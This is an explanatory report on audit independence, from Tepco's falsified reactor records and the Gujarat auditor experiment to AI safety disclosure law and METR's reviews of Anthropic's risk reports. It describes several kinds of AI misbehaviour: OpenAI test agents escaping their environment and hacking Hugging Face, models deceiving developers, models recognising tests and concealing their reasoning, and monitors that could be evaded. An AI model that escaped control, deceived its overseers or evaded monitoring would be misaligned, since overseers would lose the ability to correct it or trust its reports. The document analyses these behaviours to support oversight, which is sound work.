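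On August 29, 2002, the regulator announced that Tepco had falsified inspection reports for years, and Tepco admitted it the same evening. The false records concerned 13 of Tepco's 17 reactors, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*. The company's president and chairman resigned. All 17 reactors were out of service for a time in 2003, as the journalist Tim Shorrock recounts, and the Tokyo region came close to running short of electricity that summer.

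According to Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation*, most of the false entries dated from the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the regulator thought they had not made the reactors unsafe. That may have been right, although NIRS complained that the regulator had relied on Tepco's own calculations. Japan then had no standard for how large a crack could safely be, so in practice a reactor had to be as good as new. An engineer who sincerely thought a small crack was harmless could avoid a long shutdown by not recording it. The report would still have been misleading, because it kept the regulator from judging the crack for itself. In 2003 the government introduced a standard for cracks and made it a legal duty to keep inspection records.

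The 2002 admission was also incomplete. In January 2007 Tepco reported that it had falsified technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002 to pass compulsory government inspections, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*. The falsifications were too old for anyone to prosecute. One inspector could report only what he had seen, and Tepco searched the rest of its files only after the ministry ordered it to.

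### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

In three of these cases, people who were supposed to check a company's claims depended on that company for income. Four famous failures cannot prove that this made them lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

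Since 1996 Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state's pollution control board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air emissions and waste water. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, and the board could shut a factory or cut off its electricity. But factories were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

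The researchers worked with the board on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By lot, 233 entered a reformed system for two years, and 240 kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks of the auditor.
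- In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old system. These visits did not affect anyone's pay. The researchers could then compare the factory auditor's reading of a chimney or waste pipe with one from an engineer who had no reason to please the factory.

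For particulates, the soot and dust from factory boilers, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of factories met it, but in the repeat measurements only 41% did. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
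| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The simplest explanation for the cluster of audit readings just below the limit is that auditors wrote down numbers low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. Factories that aimed to meet the limit as cheaply as possible might honestly have ended up just below it, but then the repeat measurements would have clustered there too, and they did not.

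Under the old system, about 84% of the auditors' readings across all the pollutants were within the limits, compared with 56% of the repeat measurements. The 29-percentage-point gap is the estimated rate of false passes. The reform cut that rate by 23 points, or about 80%, but the remaining cluster of particulate readings shows that some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when they worked under the reform. This suggests that the reform changed how auditors behaved, and that the reports didn't improve only because higher pay attracted better auditors.

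### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a fall of 28%. Water pollution clearly fell, but the estimated fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

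The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The board's own records help explain this, because they show that these factories had the most to lose from honest reports. The board threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when the reading was above ten times the limit.

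The estimate depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argued against capping because those factories had long records of violations and their other samples also had very high readings.

Each year, about 30% of factories in the reformed group submitted no audit report, a share similar to that under the old system. Duflo and colleagues suspected that especially dirty factories were not reporting, so they measured final pollution at all the factories they could, including those that had filed nothing.

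### Which conclusions about independence the experiment supports

The experiment is strong evidence that the way auditors were hired, paid and checked caused the false reports in Gujarat. The factories in the reform were chosen at random, so differences between factories are unlikely to explain the result. The firms that worked under both systems also show that the same people can become more honest when their incentives change. This makes it easier to understand the BBA's poor record on certification without assuming that its staff were unusually dishonest.

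The study does not show that random assignment would work alone, because the researchers introduced the parts of the reform as a package and could not separate their effects. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, auditors might have kept a higher fee without reporting more accurately. Even with repeat measurements, lenient auditors would have had plenty of customers if they had not been randomly assigned. The best evidence on a single part concerns the bonus for accuracy. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the reform rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But all of these auditors became eligible at the same time, so something else could have contributed.

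Two years may also be too short to tell whether the engineers who repeated the measurements would eventually have colluded with the auditors. Gujarat's board punished the worst offenders, and factories elsewhere might ignore an honest report if nobody acted on it.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) raised a more basic objection, calling the old system a straw man and saying it was obvious that auditors would do better if factories did not choose and pay them. The direction of the result was easy to guess, because regulators, auditors and factories had all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable. But nobody knew how unreliable they were, or whether a practical reform could fix most of the problem, and the old system had survived for 13 years. It was also the normal arrangement. In every audit market the researchers knew of, the company hired its auditor directly. The blogger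 acknowledged that the study helped to overcome resistance within the board.

Auditor independence would have helped less at Volkswagen, because an auditor chosen by lot and paid by the government would have tested the car on the same rollers and recorded the same pass. The Gujarat researchers faced a milder version of this problem. Auditors there arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly for the day, but the engineers who repeated the readings came unannounced.

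The method also works only when a second team can repeat the measurement. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later with the same instrument. But the FAA could not have used an instrument to measure how quickly an airline pilot would recognise an MCAS failure. The agency would have needed experts to judge Boeing's assumptions, and experts can disagree honestly. Paying them for agreeing with one another, as Gujarat paid its auditors for matching the engineers, might only teach them to give the expected answer.

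Gujarat's board approved changes to its audits in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, which supported the study. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and factories pay a fixed price for audits. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reported that India's government issued national audit rules in August 2025 that also assign auditors at random and bar those with ties to the company. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argued that the country still needed the Gujarat reform's common fund to pay auditors and its repeat checks on their work.

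## What must AI developers tell governments, and when is reassurance unlawful?

Unlike a car or an aircraft, a frontier AI model doesn't need a certificate from a US regulator before it can be sold, so American law on these models mostly regulates what developers write about them. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027. The European Union's AI Act also lets officials demand access to a model itself.

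### What developers publish and what they send in confidence

Developers publish three main kinds of safety document. A framework sets out in advance how a company will test for severe dangers and what it will do about them. A system card is released with a particular model and describes its abilities, its limits, the company's tests and the safeguards it added. A risk report is the company's argument about how much danger its models pose and why it judges that level acceptable. A risk report can claim more than the evidence supports even when every result in the system card it relies on is accurate. NASA officials made a similar error when they turned accurate measurements of O-ring erosion into a safety factor of three.

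Authorities also receive documents that the public does not see. In California, these are reports of serious incidents and summaries of the dangers a company finds in its own use of its models.

Leading developers published frameworks and system cards before any law required them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for California legislators, noted that the cards vary widely in detail, which can make some models look safer than others when they are not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the bill, arguing that without legal duties, competition could push companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure.

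### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

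The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the main duties. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. When it releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The system card can serve as the transparency report.

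Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the risks of that use. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and employees' complaints to the Legislature, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, so legislators may never see them.

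SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The Hillsborough panel could compare police statements only because the first drafts had survived, and the retention requirement preserves the equivalent evidence. But SB 53 gives no official a routine right to read the unredacted version.

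### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury after somebody steals a model. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

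In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI might not have been required to report this, because nobody was hurt and outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to deceive OpenAI. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI had disclosed it anyway. The company later asked California to extend SB 53, the state's AI law, to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

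Arnold and Llerena pointed out that officials are entitled to a report only if a model deceived its developer, but they need details to judge whether it did. Even a compulsory report doesn't have to include much more than the date, a short description of the incident and the reason it qualifies.

SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

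These protections cover only employees whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents. A late amendment removed contractors, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this excludes outside testers and auditors. Kei Sugaoka, who reported Tepco's false records, worked for a contractor, so someone in his position at an AI company would not be covered. Other California law still protects employees generally when they report legal violations. SB 53 offers no financial reward, although in American corporate fraud cases, rewards had a more visible effect than job protection.

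The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, reduced from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The smallest company that could owe it has annual revenue of $500 million, and would pay at most 0.2% of that per violation.

### When a sincere mistake breaks the law

SB 53 bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own frameworks. An exception protects statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The Legislature added this exception late, in response to industry opposition.

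A developer must meet both conditions, so sincerity alone is not enough. Suppose a large developer runs 40 tests of whether a model would try to escape control, and three give worrying results. The developer then states publicly that it found no sign of such behaviour.

| What the report's author did | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the three results and hid them | No | No | Unlawful |
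| Relied on a colleague's summary and never opened the results | Yes | Doubtful | Unlawful if a careful author would have looked |
| Investigated the three and had sound reasons to blame faulty tests | Yes | Yes | Probably lawful, even if the model later escapes |

The middle row describes sincere optimism, like that of the railway executive who never saw the inspectors' sheets. Britain's proposed offence of misleading the public would not apply to that executive, because it requires dishonesty. SB 53 could apply to an AI company that was sincerely optimistic in the same way, so its standard is unusually close to the definition of misleading reassurance.

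The outcome is harder to predict when nobody has a good test. Suppose the company sincerely reports that the risk of escape is very low, but its 40 tests could not have detected a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test. If the report explains this weakness, readers can discount the conclusion. If it does not, the company might still argue that it used the best methods available and was as careful as its competitors. A court might accept that argument if it measured reasonableness by industry practice, but probably would not if it asked whether the evidence justified the company's confidence.

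SB 53 does not define "reasonable" or specify who must prove that the exception applies. A judge would usually decide after something had gone wrong, and so would be prone to hindsight bias.

The exception covers only the ban on misleading statements. A large developer that breaks its own framework can owe a penalty even if it honestly misread the framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation.

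### Complaints and lawsuits so far

The difference between misleading people about a framework and breaking it mattered in the first prominent complaint under SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The group said this rating required special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

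OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

OpenAI had explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, so the complaint makes a weaker case that the company misled readers than that it broke the framework. The complaint also exposes a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow, because a company that writes a vague rule can more easily claim to have complied with it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

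On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the hack.

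The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Unfair competition law is easier for a prosecutor to use in some ways, because it covers misleading statements about any danger, not only catastrophic ones, and California courts require proof that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company intended to deceive. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reported that the state wants changes to OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

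Bonta had opened a formal investigation in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His complaint says that OpenAI produced little in response to a subpoena, handing over public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is the state's account of a dispute still in progress, but a public auditor with a standing right to read files would not have had to start with so little material.

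Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, but they can sue under other laws. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its definitions and most of its duties resemble those in California's SB 53, including published frameworks, transparency reports and confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Developers must normally report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Because the law defines these incidents as SB 53 does, Arnold and Llerena doubted that it would have covered the Hugging Face hack either.

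New York has given more power to a regulator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, has broad authority to write rules and enforce the act. A new office there can therefore fill gaps in the reporting duties without new legislation. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the office will review companies' frameworks with a research centre at Binghamton University, which will also evaluate advanced models independently.

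As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act let the state's attorney general sue large developers for failing to report or for making false statements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The Illinois law, SB 315, adds independent audits of whether companies comply.

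### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable allows the European Commission to start enforcing them in August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

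A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the act. Before releasing a model, a company that signs the code gives the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it used, and under what conditions its justification would fail. The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The code also calls for outside evaluations in most cases. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the act, but can show this in other ways.

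| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 in some cases | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

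For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European fine would be $300 million. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and require access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. It can also fine a company that answers a demand with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the company was only negligent, so a company that sincerely believed its answer but had not checked the evidence would have little protection.

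These are the strongest powers in any of the three systems, but they have hardly been tested. The act covers models that a company puts on the European market, so it may apply late, or not at all, to a model used only inside an American laboratory.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law, as Congress has not yet enacted the proposed FRONTIER Act. In October 2026 the federal government demanded that companies notify affected parties after incidents. Such notices can be useful even if the government learns nothing from them, because victims can check their own records. Hugging Face first disclosed the July breach, five days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause.

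The main federal arrangement is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
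- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The companies met officials on December 3 to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

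Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, so a company that misses the January 1 deadline for having an auditor will not have broken any law. The accord also lacks a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the system will resemble Gujarat's old one, in which auditors falsely passed many factories. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to send them to the government.

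Other laws could still make parts of the promise enforceable. If a developer adds the external audit to its published framework, SB 53 requires it to carry out the audit. If it announces that an auditor has approved its controls when the auditor has not, it may have made a misleading statement that is unlawful in California. But a company that quietly abandoned the accord might break neither rule.

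### What developers tell investors

US securities law forbids developers that sell shares from making materially false statements to investors or telling them half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. Under the general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, the person suing must show that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. But when a company first registers shares for sale to the public, investors can sue it for a material misstatement in the registration document even if the misstatement was an honest mistake.

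Safety reassurance is often an opinion, such as "we believe the risk is low". In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration document is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that says it believes a model is safe, but has not run the tests a reasonable investor would expect, could mislead investors in the same way.

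Boeing's case shows that securities law can apply to statements about safety. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after the 737 MAX crashes, it had negligently misled investors about the plane's safety. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the findings.

However, securities law protects people who buy shares, so it covers a danger only if the danger would matter to them. A risk that falls mostly on other people and would cost the company little might not qualify. The law also restricts silence less than half-truths. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not break the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 by saying nothing, unless its silence makes something else it said misleading.

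### Does liability encourage silence?

That distinction gives companies a reason to say less. A developer that publishes ten pages about its doubts gives a prosecutor more text to search for a misleading sentence than one that publishes a short summary. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups made a related complaint about SB 53, saying that a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error risked punishing developers who had acted in good faith. They asked for 60 days to correct mistakes.

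The objection is weaker against SB 53 than against a simple ban on misleading statements. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it publishes nothing when it releases a model, and the good-faith exception protects reasonable judgements that turn out wrong. A company can also reduce its legal risk by sounding less certain. If the company in the earlier example had written that three of 40 tests gave worrying results and that it thought the tests were faulty, its statement would have been more informative and harder to attack. But SB 53 requires only summaries, so fear of liability could still discourage a company from publishing more detail.

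A company might also avoid finding out about a danger. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report its risk assessments but no law sets a minimum standard for them, it has a reason to assess less rigorously or not at all. They recommend setting minimum requirements for assessments, keeping sensitive details confidential, and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports so that those that look hardest for problems are not put at a disadvantage.

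After California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, an expert group advising the state compared AI developers to cigarette companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The group's June 2025 report, as the Assembly committee quotes it, argued that frontier developers similarly have the fullest information about their products' risks, and that policymakers and outside experts should have access to it. The committee also noted that the group emphasized independent evaluation of developers' safety measures. Disclosure rules rely on a company to describe its own evidence, and an evaluator with access to that evidence can check the description and notice what is missing.

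The comparison with tobacco understates the difficulty for AI. Scientists outside the industry linked smoking to lung cancer by studying smokers, without the companies' files. Outsiders cannot do an equivalent study of a model that only its developer can use. Independent access also answers much of the objection about silence, because an evaluator, like an auditor with a right to read files, can often tell whether a developer was honestly unaware of something or concealed it.

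An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature removed them to satisfy the bill's opponents. As a result, an outsider in California can examine a developer's evidence only if the company agrees or an investigator forces the company to share it.

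## What have reviewers and insiders found in AI developers' risk reports?

Some frontier developers have voluntarily let outside bodies assess their claims with some access to non-public evidence. The fullest public record concerns Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published five assessments of Anthropic's claims between October 2025 and November 2026.

A reviewer may find that a company's conclusion was wrong, that it was right but the report did not establish it, or that the evidence cannot show whether it was right. METR agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it was much less satisfied with Anthropic's reasons.

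### The 2025 pilot

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend. Anthropic wrote its first report on misalignment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations it might later place on itself. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. They argued that Claude Opus 4 made too many errors on long tasks to carry out a complicated plan and could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting one. They also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

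METR began its review in August 2025. Anthropic gave it the full report, including the passages it planned to redact, along with sample test data and a draft critique by an internal team. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and one of the answers needed correcting.

Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can read it for signs of bad intentions. A developer that penalises alarming thoughts during training may teach a model to stop writing them down without changing what it does. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may well have been sincere, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have corrected it if nobody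 outside had questioned it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might recognise tests and act on bad goals without reasoning about either in writing. If so, its good behaviour in Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence than the company assumed, much as Volkswagen cars' low emissions in the laboratory were weak evidence of their emissions on the road. METR thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. The review process also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine.

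METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which mattered for judging Opus 4's capabilities. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but reached only one before publishing. That employee's account broadly matched the answers. But if one in five relevant employees had known of an error, a single interview with a randomly chosen employee would have had an 80% chance of missing it. METR acknowledged that its practices at that stage would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

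### Right answers with weak support

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk from misaligned actions by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, was also very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed a copy of the report that included five passages redacted from the public version. Before finishing an updated review in March, METR also saw an internal Anthropic review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

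METR again agreed with the conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that similar behaviour might remain undiscovered. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

Those weeks of use are evidence that the model does not misbehave often, but they provide less evidence about rare failures, just as 24 successful shuttle flights could not show which of NASA's risk estimates was right. This evidence was also not yet available when Anthropic wrote the report, so an official who had to decide then would have had only the weaker argument.

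Two months later, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It based this partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted its earlier finding that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before AI could automate the work completely.

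METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but probably would not have done so on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

A report with weak support may not be misleading, because its author may have left out better evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes an Anthropic report that relied heavily on non-public material, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company. It did not judge whether Anthropic was justified in withholding the material.

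METR published two versions each of the March and May reviews, one on the report it first received and one on the corrections Anthropic planned. It recommended the first version to readers. Publishing both versions lets a company correct its mistakes while keeping them on record.

### The August 2026 ratings

Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi pointed out that the company can change the policy at any time and promises only to work towards regular external review.

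Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the situation as of July 15. It ran to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and raised the rating for risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because models scored so well on its best tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

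Anthropic also retroactively worsened its rating for known kinds of weapons after a failure in its filters. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on platforms where contractors rated the answers of Anthropic's models. About 50,000 contractors had held 133 million conversations there. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use, but it concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems it did not know about.

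This is the clearest case of Anthropic deciding that one of its own conclusions had been too favourable. The February report had not treated the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. Whether that report gave misleading reassurance is debatable, since the same fault had kept the conversations out of the company's monitoring. But Anthropic still had the transcripts, and nobody had looked at them. The case resembles that of the railway executive who never opened the inspectors' sheets, except that nobody at Anthropic seems to have known there were transcripts to check. METR reviewed a different section and played no part in the discovery.

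In another unusual check on the August report, Anthropic gave one of its own models, Mythos 5, access to internal documents and had it assess the report's honesty. The model judged the report mostly candid, but found that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported and that the report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. A review by the company's own model is not independent, especially when the report is about whether the company's models can be trusted. But the criticism was specific enough for Anthropic's staff to check against the documents.

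The report also listed reasons to doubt its own conclusions. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* highlighted Anthropic's warning that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and may understand how people are monitoring them. A legislator who saw only the word "low" would have missed these doubts.

### Why METR could agree with an inadequate report

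*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment of the new misalignment rating that October. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic offered evaluators wider access, and they saw only the company's internal version of the report. They described their review as relatively lightweight.

Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July. Yet they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed with the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

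These judgements are consistent. To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned model needs harmful aims and the ability to carry them out despite the safeguards. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after all the tests there is still a 20% chance that a model has harmful aims, but only a 1-in-200 chance that a model with such aims could do catastrophic damage. The overall risk is then 0.1%:

0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001

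A reviewer could call that risk low and still consider a 20% chance of harmful aims far too high. If a later model had the same chance of harmful aims but a 25% chance of succeeding, the risk would rise to 5%. A model's limited ability justifies accepting its rating today but offers little reassurance about the next model.

METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic also changed with each review. In March it relied partly on weeks of uneventful public use, in May on its own tests, and in October on limited model capabilities. None of these reasons shows that Anthropic would recognise a misaligned model.

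Models that recognise tests can behave better in real use than in the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often tried to work out what a test was for. They respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, and models that scored better in the tests tended to behave better in real use. These results are encouraging for ordinary warnings but less informative about rare, serious misconduct, which OpenAI acknowledges may not appear in either setting.

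Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such examples can be reasonable, since a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help a person or a model evade it. But a company can still say how often and how seriously its monitoring has failed without explaining how to exploit the failures. If it leaves out that summary as well as the details, the public version will be more reassuring than the internal one.

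### The November assessment

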